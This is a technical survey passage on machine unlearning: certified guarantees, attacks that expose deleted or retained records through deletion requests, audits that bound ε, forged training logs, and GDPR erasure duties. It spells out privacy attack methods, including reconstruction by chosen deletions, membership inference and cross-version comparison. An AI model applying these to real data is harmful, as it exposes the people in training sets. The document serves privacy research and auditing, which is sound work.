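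"Adaptive Machine Unlearning" proves a guarantee that holds for all adaptive requests, under two conditions. The method must already work for fixed requests, and everything the developer publishes must be differentially private with respect to the method's random choices, such as who went into which shard. People see only the published results before choosing their requests, so by post-processing the requests can't depend much on the method's random choices. The assignment to shards then looks almost as random as it would after a new shuffle. Methods that draw fresh noise after each request, such as Sekhari and colleagues', don't have this problem.

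In Gupta and colleagues' version, the developer publishes only noisy votes, and every answer uses up some of a privacy budget. By their formula, if the total budget is ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and each answer uses 0.01, the developer would have to retrain everything after 27 answers. They acknowledge that their constants won't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings, and the noise in their experiments was too small for the theorem to apply.

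Chourasia and Shah object that this guarantee doesn't protect the deleted record even when it holds perfectly. Their sums and medians involve no random choices for Gupta and colleagues' noise to hide. The unlearned result always equals the retrained one, yet it still reveals the record. I think the objection is correct, but it doesn't make the theorem wrong, because the theorem only shows when unlearning matches retraining under adaptive requests. Chourasia and Shah show that matching retraining may not be enough to protect the record.

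### Stored results that leak slowly

The second reason applies even if nobody reacts to the published models. Many methods store intermediate results to speed up later deletions. These results may still contain information about deleted records, and later models can leak it a little at a time.

Suppose a developer repeatedly publishes how many people in a dataset have a certain disease, adding fresh Laplace noise with standard deviation 1.4 each time. One person leaves, but a hidden variable still records their diagnosis. If they had the disease, the developer's program adds 0.5 to every later count. Each count on its own satisfies certified unlearning with ε = 0.5. But if the true count stays the same, the average of 1,000 published counts is off by about 0.045, so a reader can tell whether the person had the disease by checking whether the average is about 0.5 above a whole number.

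Chourasia and Shah prove their version with a slightly different program, which adds the share of all deleted people who had the disease, so each person's trace shrinks as more people leave. They show that the worst-case ratio between the two possibilities grows without limit, and conclude that an observer can eventually identify the record. That conclusion doesn't follow for their program, because the outcomes with extreme ratios become vanishingly rare. For the tenth person to leave, at ε = 1, all later counts together carry only about 0.05 nats of information, which limits an attacker's advantage to 16 percentage points. The argument does work if the trace doesn't shrink, as with the constant 0.5 above.

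How serious this is depends on how quickly a deleted record's influence on the stored results fades. Chourasia and Shah seem too harsh in saying that methods with hidden states can't be trusted, including one version of *Descent-to-Delete*. In the earlier example, the developer keeps the weights from before the noise was added, and 39 gradient steps per request divide any old difference by 20. A deleted record's trace is therefore 20 times smaller in the second model after the deletion than in the first, and 400 times smaller in the third. For requests fixed in advance, the whole series reveals hardly more about that record than the first model does. The danger is greater with stored results that the developer never updates after a deletion.

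### Protecting current records to protect deleted ones

Chourasia and Shah's remedy brings differential privacy back. They forbid hidden states, so each new model may depend only on the current data, the request and the last published model. They also require two guarantees: differential privacy for the records still in the data, and a stricter deletion guarantee for records that have left. If requests can depend on up to p earlier models, the deleted record's total is at most

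ε_deletion + p · ε_privacy,

measured as Rényi divergence. With a deletion guarantee of 0.1 and a privacy guarantee of 0.5 per model, requests that depend on three earlier models give a total of 1.6. The reasoning is again post-processing and composition. Other people's requests can carry only as much information about a record as the models they saw, and differential privacy limits that amount.

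They also prove that some privacy for current records is necessary. Suppose an attacker can use the original model to tell two neighbouring datasets apart, with an advantage of 90 percentage points over guessing, and can do the same with a model after deletion. The attacker can run the first test, choose requests that encode the result in the retained data, and then recover it by running the second test on the later model. The combined attack has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 points. If both advantages are 10 points, the combined advantage is 1 point.

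To meet both requirements, Chourasia and Shah use noisy gradient descent for training and deletion, much as Langevin unlearning does. For a strongly convex loss, the number of steps per deletion grows only with the logarithm of ε_privacy/ε_deletion. But the developer has to add noise for everyone from the start. Avoiding this noise was the main advantage of unlearning over differential privacy, so a developer who expects adaptive requests loses most of that advantage.

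Cohen and colleagues object that the definition is too strict in one respect and too weak in another. The definition rules out publishing an exact sum, and even a public bulletin board where people can post messages and later remove them. The bulletin board fails because somebody may read a message and request a deletion in response, and the definition forbids later outputs from showing that effect.

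Certified unlearning is too weak because it applies to each release separately. Cohen and colleagues describe a program whose records are binary strings. At first it ignores the data and publishes a random string, say 0110. When somebody deletes the record 1011, the program publishes the XOR of that record and the first string, which has a 1 where their digits differ and a 0 where they agree. The result is 1101. Every string was equally likely in each release, so neither release reveals anything on its own. Retraining would also produce a random string, so the program satisfies certified unlearning with ε = 0. But anyone who sees both published strings can XOR them to recover the deleted record, 1011.

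Each release is also differentially private on its own. Composition doesn't apply, because it requires the second release to be private even for somebody who has seen the first. The program needs no hidden state either, since it can reuse the string it published.

Chourasia and Shah can reply that the attacker needs a release from before the deletion, and that they exclude such releases. Without that exclusion, the guarantee has to cover all the releases together. Differential privacy for the whole series would provide this and would also prevent the subtraction of means. But Cohen and colleagues point out that it can greatly reduce accuracy, and that some problems that a developer can solve privately for a single release have no accurate private solution once the data keep changing.

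## What the people who remain are exposed to

Differential privacy protects everyone in the data, but an unlearning certificate covers only the deleted records. An unlearned model can therefore satisfy the certificate while revealing the retained records completely. People whose records remain might accept this if the original model had already revealed as much about them, but a deletion can also expose data that the original model had hidden.

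### The exact median

Cohen and colleagues give an example with 23 numbers: ten 0s, twelve 1s and one number w, which is either 0.25 or 0.75. The median is the twelfth number in order, which is 1 whatever w is. Then someone whose number is 1 asks to have it deleted. Of the 22 numbers left, the two in the middle are w and 1. If the developer publishes the lower one as the new median, everyone who sees it learns w. Publishing the average of the two would also reveal w.

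The developer carried out the deletion exactly, so the certificate holds with ε = 0. But the deletion revealed the number contributed by someone who had not requested a deletion. The person who left may have been an attacker who contributed a 1 planning to delete it later.

Cohen and colleagues concede that the example is controversial, since one could argue that nobody should publish an exact median of sensitive data, which is always somebody's record. Their extreme version is a function that publishes nothing while there are at least n records, and publishes all of them once there are fewer. Deleting one of n records then exposes everyone who remains, but the fault clearly lies with the function. They therefore look for a task that a developer can carry out privately on fixed data, but that exposes the retained people as soon as the developer has to support deletions.

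### Rebuilding a dataset by deleting records

Researchers have proved that deletion can expose the people who remain, even on a task that a differentially private algorithm solves accurately for any fixed dataset, with ε and δ that approach zero as the dataset grows. If a developer keeps solving that task accurately after each deletion, as retraining would, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost all the others. The number of records the attacker needs grows with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

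The construction starts from a simpler task. Each record is an identity number from 1 to n, and the developer publishes a count of the numbers that appear 2, 5, 8, and so on times. Adding or removing one record changes this count by at most 1, so noise of about 1/ε makes a single release private.

Suppose the data contain one record for each number in a secret group, plus 3n copies of every number from 1 to n. The attacker controls the copies. To find out how many members of the secret group are in some set of numbers, the attacker deletes two copies of each number in that set. The table shows this for n = 4, where the secret group contains 2 and 3 and the attacker asks about 1 and 2.

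| Number | In the secret group? | Records before | Records after | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Only number 2 leaves a remainder of 2, so the developer publishes 1 plus a little noise, where the 1 is the number of secret members among numbers 1 and 2. The attacker then deletes a third copy of each, which resets the remainders for the next question. There are enough copies for n questions. Dwork and Yekhanin had already shown that the answers to n suitable questions reveal nearly the whole group, unless the typical error is at least on the order of √n.

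This attack is impractical because it takes 3n² records to expose about n/2 people. But Dwork and Yekhanin's questions are fixed in advance, so Cohen and colleagues can write them into the task. The attacker's records are now blank entries marked with a star, and the number of stars determines which question the developer must answer. The task allows a miscount of up to k stars, so the developer can count them privately. The attacker moves to the next question by deleting 3k stars. If each release answers t questions at once, the attacker needs only 3kn/t stars.

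For example, let n be a billion, with half of those numbers in the data, and let k = 20 and t = 100,000. The attacker then needs 600,000 stars, about 0.1% of all records. If each release has ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, with half of ε spent on counting the stars, each answer needs noise of about 3,100, or a tenth of √n.

The privacy of each release doesn't prevent the attack because privacy losses add up across releases. The attacker uses 10,000 releases, so composition only guarantees ε = 10,000 for the people who remain. Differential privacy for the whole series, known as privacy under continual release, would protect them, but then the answers could not stay accurate. Cohen and colleagues adapted the attack from earlier work by Jain and others on this gap between one release and many. They added the observation that it exposes people who never asked for deletion.

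The theorem has a technical weakness in that, to work with so few records, it lets δ shrink more slowly than the usual 1/n. If δ is below 1/n, the number of records must grow faster than log n, though this is still a tiny share of a large dataset.

The task is also very artificial, since no real analysis chooses its question by counting blank entries. The theorem doesn't show that image classifiers or regressions leak this way, and Cohen and colleagues stress that some existing unlearning algorithms may be safe. The theorem does show that a private first release, followed by unlearning that faithfully imitates retraining, doesn't always protect the people who remain. A better unlearning algorithm wouldn't help with this task, because any algorithm that answers accurately for the current data is vulnerable.

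Cohen and colleagues also attack an ordinary method, k-means clustering, which assigns each number to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the mean of its cluster, repeating until nothing changes. Suppose it has divided six numbers into {0, 3, 9} and {12, 14, 22}, with centres 4 and 16. The attacker owns the 22 and deletes it. The right-hand centre moves left, the 9 joins the right-hand cluster, and the new centres are 1.5 and about 11.7. An attacker who knows that the left cluster shrank from three numbers to two can recover somebody else's number by calculating 3 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 9. The attacker can often work out the cluster sizes because they have to be whole numbers. In simulations with two clusters, this attack exposed retained numbers several times during the deletions.

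### A definition for the people who remain

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that accepts whatever the first release reveals and assumes that the attacker knows the deleted records. It limits only what the later releases add. Let A(D) be the first release and A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ) the release after the deletion of y₁ to yᵢ. Cohen and colleagues call A k-undeleted-safe if a single simulator, Sim, can meet the following condition for any dataset and any series of at most k deletions:

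Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yᵢ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yᵢ)),

where ≈ can stand for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. The simulator is a program that forges the whole series of releases from the first release and the deleted records, without access to the retained ones. If its forgeries look like the real series, an attacker could have run the same program, so the real releases reveal nothing further about the people who remain. Stronger versions let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous release.

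An exact sum satisfies the definition because the simulator can subtract each deleted number from the first sum. A public bulletin board also satisfies it, because the simulator can remove the deleted posts from the original board. The exact median does not. In the example with 23 numbers, the simulator is given the first median and the deleted number, both 1, but no information about w. For at least one of the two possible values of w, its output will be wrong at least half the time.

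Adding noise to the sum also protects the retained people, starting with the first release. Suppose a developer publishes the sum of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 with noise of 4.84, which gives ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001. After each deletion, the developer subtracts the departing number from the noisy sum. The retained people keep ε = 1 however many others leave, because the developer never uses their data again. Publishing a new sum with fresh noise each time would bring their total to ε = 101 after 100 deletions. Protecting the deleted people too would require the error to grow at least with the logarithm of the number of deletions.

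The same approach works for any model that the developer can calculate from a short list of sums. The developer publishes the sums once with noise, then subtracts what each deleted record contributed. In linear regression, a developer who publishes only exact weights fails the definition because deletions can reveal C, the table of summed products of the features. C is a set of totals and not anyone's record, but the original weights did not reveal it. An attacker who knows a deleted record and sees the weights before and after can learn something about C from the equation behind the reconstruction attack on regression, and can work out all of C after as many suitable deletions as there are features. If the developer instead starts from noisy versions of C and the other sums, every later model can be calculated from those and the deleted records. No such short list is known for a deep network.

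Undeleted-safety doesn't require the developer to delete anything. A developer who publishes an ordinary model once and ignores all deletion requests satisfies it, because there are no later changes to forge. The definition therefore has to be paired with a deletion guarantee.

### What stricter and looser definitions forbid

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets a much stricter standard called deletion-compliance, which later papers also call deletion-as-compliance or deletion-as-confidentiality. It compares the real world with one in which the deleted person never sent the company any data. The company's memory and everything other people have seen must look almost the same in both worlds. Even a gap in storage that shows the size of an erased file would violate the standard.

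Anyone may ask for deletion later, so the company can't show one user's data to another even before a request. This rule forbids bulletin boards, exact sums and exact medians. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker version of the rule for companies that share data with others who also delete it on request.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, separate deletion from secrecy. Under their definition, once a person's data is deleted, the company's memory must contain nothing about that person except what others have already seen. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this definition would let a bulletin board keep every post that somebody had read.

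Their own definition, deletion-as-control, requires that after a deletion, the company's memory could plausibly have come from other people's messages alone. The comparison uses those messages exactly as people sent them, even if the messages repeat the deleted person's data. If Alice deletes a post that Bob has copied, the company must remove Alice's post but may keep Bob's copy.

The definition forbids keeping Alice's record, or a result that depends noticeably on it. A differentially private model can stay as it is when people leave, so its accuracy doesn't fall. Certified unlearning is stricter, because if everybody leaves, the final model should be no better than one trained on no data.

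Deletion-as-control accepts retraining, however, so it doesn't prevent the attacks on retained records. The table compares the definitions on three simple cases.

| Definition | Exact sum, updated after each deletion | Exact median, updated after each deletion | Ordinary model, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified unlearning | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Deletion-as-control | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
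| Deletion-compliance | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Undeleted-safety | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Differential privacy for all releases together | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### The privacy onion effect

Before these attacks, experiments on neural networks had shown that deleting one person's data can expose another person. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used a strong membership inference attack to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images was. To make the scores reliable, they averaged over 200,000 models. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the rest and repeated the attack.

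At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of all training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. If exposure were a fixed property of each image, the rate for those 45,000 should have stayed at 0.1% after the others were removed, but it rose to 0.6%. Removing the most exposed images cut the overall rate by a factor of about two, instead of the expected 15. This is called the onion effect because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another.

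Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Chance hardly affected the scores, since two separate sets of 100,000 models had 4,974 of their 5,000 most exposed images in common. Removing 5,000 random images made no difference, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The remaining images also stayed just as exposed when the researchers replaced the removed images with 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled ones, which means the network was not simply using freed capacity to memorise other images.

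The most likely explanation is that an unusual image stands out less when the training data include similar ones. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a support vector machine, whose boundary depends on the few records closest to it. If those records are removed, the next closest ones determine the boundary, much as w became the median.

They tested the idea on ten of the images whose exposure had risen most. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's advantage over guessing on these ten from 42 to 80 percentage points. Removing only 25 images chosen for each target produced more than half of that increase. The same procedure added only 8 points for ten random targets, and 12 for ten images that had been almost perfectly safe. An attacker who can choose which records to delete could therefore try to expose a particular person, though with much more success against some people than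 others.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text containing real email addresses, each appearing once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed every address it reproduced, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text. The new model reproduced addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal. The newly exposed addresses had already been relatively likely under the first model, so they were probably already close to being extractable.

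Borkar and colleagues also saw new addresses appear after removing a random tenth of them, whereas random removal had no effect in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. Borkar's team also retrained five models without removing anything, and fewer new addresses appeared in these in every trial, so hardware randomness is an unlikely cause. But these comparison models apparently kept the original data order, while removing text changes which passages are grouped together in training. This regrouping may account for part of the difference. Keeping everyone's data doesn't solve the problem either, because adding more addresses to the training text made existing ones up to about 7.5 times as likely to be extracted.

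Both experiments retrained the model fully. Approximate methods can add another risk, because many of them continue training on the retain set and may overfit it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that four such methods made a significant share of the retained images easier to identify.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, tested retraining and four faster methods on three image datasets. In all 15 combinations, an established attack correctly classified more of the retained images as training data after unlearning than before, by 3 to 15 percentage points. With retraining on CIFAR-10, the share rose from 80.3% to 92.9%, though another table in the paper gives 90.9%. These comparisons don't include false-positive rates, so the attack may have classified more images as training data whether or not they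 were. That makes them weaker evidence than Carlini and colleagues' results.

An attacker who sees the model both before and after deletion can do even better. With retraining on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues recognised 96.1% of the retained images by combining the two models' predictions. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that people who request deletions can do this too, by querying the model before and after and using the difference against those who stay.

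Differential privacy limits these effects because its guarantee holds for every dataset. Removing other people's records can't raise a retained person's exposure above the bound, although ε doubles if the attacker sees two models. Fu and colleagues tested this with an attack that sorted images into retained, deleted and never used. Private training at ε = 5 on CIFAR-10 reduced the attack's score from 63% to 35%, about what guessing would achieve, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 68% to 50%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the attack's score to 44% and left the model's accuracy at 63%, but it gives no guarantee against a better attack.

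## Testing whether an unlearned model meets its guarantee

A certificate puts an upper limit on ε, but the limit holds only if the proof's assumptions are true and the code does what the proof describes. Most unlearning methods for deep networks have no certificate. An audit estimates a lower limit on ε. The auditor attacks the unlearned models, measures how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that success rate.

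### From an attacker's success to a bound on ε

Suppose an attacker sees one model at a time and guesses whether the developer unlearned the forget set or retrained without it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is now the share of retrained models that the attacker takes for unlearned ones. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of unlearned models that the attacker takes for retrained ones. If the two kinds of model are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, both rates cannot be small at once, and rearranging the inequality gives

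ε ≥ the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

If δ is tiny, an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40% mean that ε is at least ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, so a developer's claim of ε = 1 would be wrong.

The auditor can only estimate the attacker's two error rates, so a careful audit uses the highest rates consistent with the data. An attacker who makes no mistakes on 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models could still have true error rates as high as 3.6% (at 95% confidence). The audit would then show only that ε ≥ 3.3, even if the true ε is infinite.

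A high bound therefore refutes a certificate. A low bound may mean that the method has forgotten the data, but it doesn't confirm the certificate, because the attack may be poor or the auditor may have tested too few models. An attacker who guesses by flipping a coin, for example, gets a bound of zero for every model, including one that has forgotten nothing.

### Why weak attacks flatter unlearning

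Many early evaluations applied a single rule to all records, such as one threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose a network's confidence on photograph A is typically 90% after retraining and 60% after unlearning, while on photograph B it is typically 60% after retraining and 90% after unlearning. Both models then produce one confidence of 90% and one of 60%, so no single rule applied to both photographs can tell the models apart. An attacker who knows the typical confidences for each photograph can tell them apart on both.

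In 2024, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* measured how much this matters. The researchers trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, they used some of these models to estimate the network's usual confidence when it had unlearned the image and when it had never been trained on it. They then used these estimates to attack the other models.

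Before unlearning, the attack fitted to each image and the best single-rule attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the single-rule attack was right less than 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The per-image attack's advantage over guessing was still two to three times as large as the single-rule attack's. Some forgotten images became easier to identify than before unlearning. But both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that takes less compute may be good enough for choosing between methods.

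The gap was larger for PaLM 2, a Google language model that the researchers fine-tuned on invented private details, false answers and random strings. The fitted attack stayed at least 80% accurate on the private details and false answers throughout unlearning. Two passes of unlearning hid the random strings well, but further passes made the model's loss on them so unusually high that the attack regained its original accuracy by the tenth pass.

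The fitted attack isn't the strongest possible one either. It relies on a model's rescaled confidence following a bell curve, but an unlearning method can produce a distribution with two peaks, which the attack handles badly.

The first large competition on unlearning, held at NeurIPS in 2023, also evaluated each record separately. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, in which a network that estimates age from photographs of faces had to forget some of the people in its training data. The competition drew 1,121 teams, and each entry had to finish in about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

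The organisers applied each entry to many networks trained with different random seeds and retrained many others for comparison. For each forgotten photograph, they tried many confidence thresholds for telling the two groups of networks apart, converted the error rates to ε with the formula above, and kept the largest value. They combined these values into one score and lowered it if the entry's networks were less accurate than the retrained ones. The best entries beat previously published methods, and versions of the test that needed less computation ranked the top entries in nearly the same order.

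These ε values were suitable for ranking entries but not for refuting a certificate. The formula treated the measured error rates as exact, and picking the best of many thresholds on the same networks tends to exaggerate ε. The values could also be too low, because the attack used only one number per network and photograph and may have missed traces elsewhere in the weights.

Later work focuses more on individual records. *SMI* (2026) describes proposals to measure how completely a model has forgotten each record, instead of only testing whether an attacker still identifies the record as training data. But the field has no standard test. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can pass one test and fail another, and warns that companies could publish only the results that suit them.

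### Guessing which batches a network has forgotten

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, designed an audit whose result is a proper lower bound on ε, at 95% confidence. It builds on audits of differential privacy that plant many test records in the training data. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it works as follows:

1. The auditor sets aside 4,500 training images as candidates for deletion and divides them into batches. The other 40,500 images are the retain set.
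2. A random half of the batches joins the retain set for training. The unlearning method then has to remove exactly those batches.
3. The auditor sees only the unlearned network and guesses which batches it once trained on. The auditor may skip uncertain batches but has to name equal numbers of "deleted" and "never used" ones.
4. The auditor repeats this with new random halves and averages the number of correct guesses.

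The auditor also knows the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. Before the game, the auditor runs training and unlearning many times to learn how the network's confidence on each image differs between the two cases.

To convert the score into ε, Sarmasarkar and colleagues use the earlier result that two certified unlearned models with the same retain set are 2ε-indistinguishable from each other, here with δ = 0. With M equally likely choices, the auditor can then name the right one with probability at most

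e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1).

For example, there are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so guessing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and ε = 1 would allow a success rate of at most 28%. A similar count covers guesses that are partly right.

The second dataset was the text of Shakespeare's plays, on which a small network learned to predict the next character. The auditor divided the lines of 33 roles into 400 chunks. The table shows the lower bounds on ε. "Random split" means that the candidates for deletion were random images, and "separate classes" means that they came almost entirely from classes absent from the retain set.

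| Method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-type step plus a little noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating the two, with a forgetting step in every second update | 101 | 0 | 0.17 to 13.2 |
| Alternating the two, with a forgetting step in every fifth update | 96 | 66 | 13.8 |
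| Noisy fine-tuning (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
| Rewind-to-delete (certified) | very small | very small | not tested |

The Newton-type method of Zhang and colleagues had the highest bound. After unlearning, the network still classified 67% of the forget set correctly, compared with 51% of the test images. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say the certificate fails because it requires a convex loss. I think that is slightly unfair, because the theorem does cover non-convex networks, but it would require far more noise than the 0.001 per weight used here. Raising the noise to 0.01 cut the bound to 0.2, but test accuracy fell to 19%.

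Further training on the retain set has no step that removes anything, so high bounds are expected. Alternating updates worked much better when the forget set had its own classes, probably because the network then loses those classes altogether and does equally poorly on deleted and never-used images. On the Shakespeare text, stronger and longer forgetting steps lowered the bound from 13.2 to 0.17.

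### How to read these bounds

A bound of 80 refers to the whole forget set, here 2,250 images at once, so it does not mean odds of e^80 against the person whose record was deleted. For the uncertified methods, the auditor made 3,000 guesses about single images in each run. By the formula, a bound of 81.5 means that about 66% of those guesses were right. The odds for a typical image were therefore about 2 to 1, which a per-record ε of 0.7 would already allow. This is still a clear failure to forget, but a far smaller one than ε = 80 for a single record would mean.

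The bounds for the two datasets aren't comparable either. On Shakespeare, the auditor made only 100 guesses per run, so even perfect guessing would give a bound of about 34. The bound of 16.1 corresponds to guessing correctly roughly 88% of the time, which is more often than on CIFAR-100.

Comparing certified with uncertified methods also needs care, because the two groups were audited differently. The noise in certified methods hides single images so well that the auditor used six batches of 750 images instead. With 100 runs, even a perfect auditor could then prove a lower bound on ε of only 3.2, whereas the limit with single images is about 1,000. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited the loss-raising method with nine batches of 500, its lower bound fell from 90 to 1.3. When both groups are audited in batches, the gap between them is therefore more like 1.3 against 0 than 90 against 0.

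The certified methods probably forget better. But for noisy fine-tuning (which Koloskova and Koyejo also helped develop), the audit's bound stayed near zero even when the certificate allowed ε = 100,000, so the audit couldn't distinguish a strong certificate from an almost meaningless one. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its proof covers only a slow form of training, which left the original network about 4% accurate, so there was little to forget.

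To find out whether low bounds come from effective unlearning or a weak audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested simple convex models, where the auditor could examine the weights directly. When they clipped a model and added noise for a certificate of ε = 10, the audit proved ε ≥ 2.5. For Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step on a one-parameter model, with a certificate of ε = 100, the audit proved only ε ≥ 2.3. The noise has to cover the worst possible error, and the real error was about a fifth of that. For logistic regression, the real error was 0.003% of the worst possible error, and the audit's lower bound on ε was zero. Some low bounds therefore occur because the certificate requires more noise than the particular data need.

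The main test also assumes δ = 0, but methods with Gaussian noise need a positive δ. Allowing for a positive δ adds a term that grows with the number of possible guesses, and with thousands of batches even δ = 0.0000000001 would make the test useless. A high bound could in principle come from the rare events that a positive δ permits. The audit also doesn't cover an attacker who kept a copy of the model from before the deletion.

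### Why the final weights cannot settle the matter

This kind of audit tests a method, and the auditor has to repeat training and unlearning dozens of times. It doesn't test whether the company applied the method to a particular person's record, which is what someone who asked for deletion wants to know.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it meets its unlearning guarantee, because different data can lead to the same model. For example, 0.2 and 0.6 have the same mean as 0.4 and 0.4, so the mean can't show whether 0.6 was in the data.

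For neural networks, they show how a company could exploit this. Suppose the company keeps a training log that lists every intermediate set of weights and the batch of records that produced the next one. An inspector can check the log by repeating individual steps. To hide a record, the company replaces each logged batch that contains it with one that doesn't but would have changed the weights almost identically. This replacement, called forging, leaves the model unchanged but makes the log show a training run that never used the record.

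Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network for handwritten digits by drawing random batches and keeping the one whose training step most closely matched the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step produced weights that differed from the originals by about 0.000001. Large batches are easier to forge because their average gradients are more alike. They conclude that unlearning, like differential privacy, is a property of the procedure, and that an inspector can only audit whether the company ran the right procedure.

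Thudi and colleagues overstate their result when they also say that it invalidates all existing approximate methods. It defeats any definition that requires only that some training run without the record could have produced these weights. Certified unlearning compares the probabilities of whole sets of models under two specified procedures, so one model that both could produce doesn't contradict it. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, provided somebody verifies that the company used the certified algorithm.

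Most replies have disputed how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument by Baluta and others that an inspector should accept no error, because a computer repeating the same calculation should get exactly the same result. All existing forgeries would fail that test. Suliman and colleagues consider it too strict, because an inspector with different hardware gets small rounding differences even from an honest log. They measured those differences and found that the errors in forgeries are usually several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector can still detect them. They suspect that finding an exact forgery made of valid images may be computationally infeasible.

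*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that batches drawn from realistic data will almost never match closely enough. A forger would need very unusual records, which statistical tests could reveal.

These replies make a complete log more trustworthy, but they don't make the final weights more informative, and they depend on nobody finding a better way to forge. Cryptography offers a firmer check. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the company publishes a digital fingerprint of its data and model, then proves that it ran the agreed training and unlearning programs and that the deleted record is no longer in the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known kinds of forging. Such proofs show what the company did to one model, but presumably not that it destroyed every older copy.

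### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to erase personal data without undue delay in certain cases, for example when a person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The article doesn't mention trained models. Whether the duty extends to a model depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

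The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. In it, the Board rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the risk that somebody extracts training data about people from the model itself has to be insignificant, and so does the risk that somebody obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, and the Board set no numerical threshold.

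A certificate only bounds the difference between the unlearned model and a reference model. If ε is small for all of a person's records together, the unlearned model reveals hardly anything about those records that the reference model would not. If the reference model is retrained on the retain set, this seems a reasonable technical meaning of erasure from a model. But retained records may still contain information about the same person.

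A certificate also does not make the model anonymous, because the Board's test covers everyone in the training data, including the people whose data remains. Differential privacy with a small ε for each person comes closer to meeting that test, but a regulator still has to decide how small ε must be for the risk to count as "insignificant".

Audits fit the Board's approach more directly. The Opinion says regulators should examine evidence that includes documentation of how the company built the model and the model's resistance to membership inference, reconstruction and similar attacks. A failed audit is strong evidence against a claim of anonymity. How much a pass supports the claim depends on the strength of the attacks used, so passing a single-rule attack that takes little compute should count for little.

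The regulation also requires the company to demonstrate that it complies. A proof about an algorithm isn't enough without evidence that the company ran that algorithm on the right records. If the company has already published the earlier model's weights, somebody may well be reasonably likely to compare the two versions, and neither the certificate nor the 2026 audit covers that comparison.
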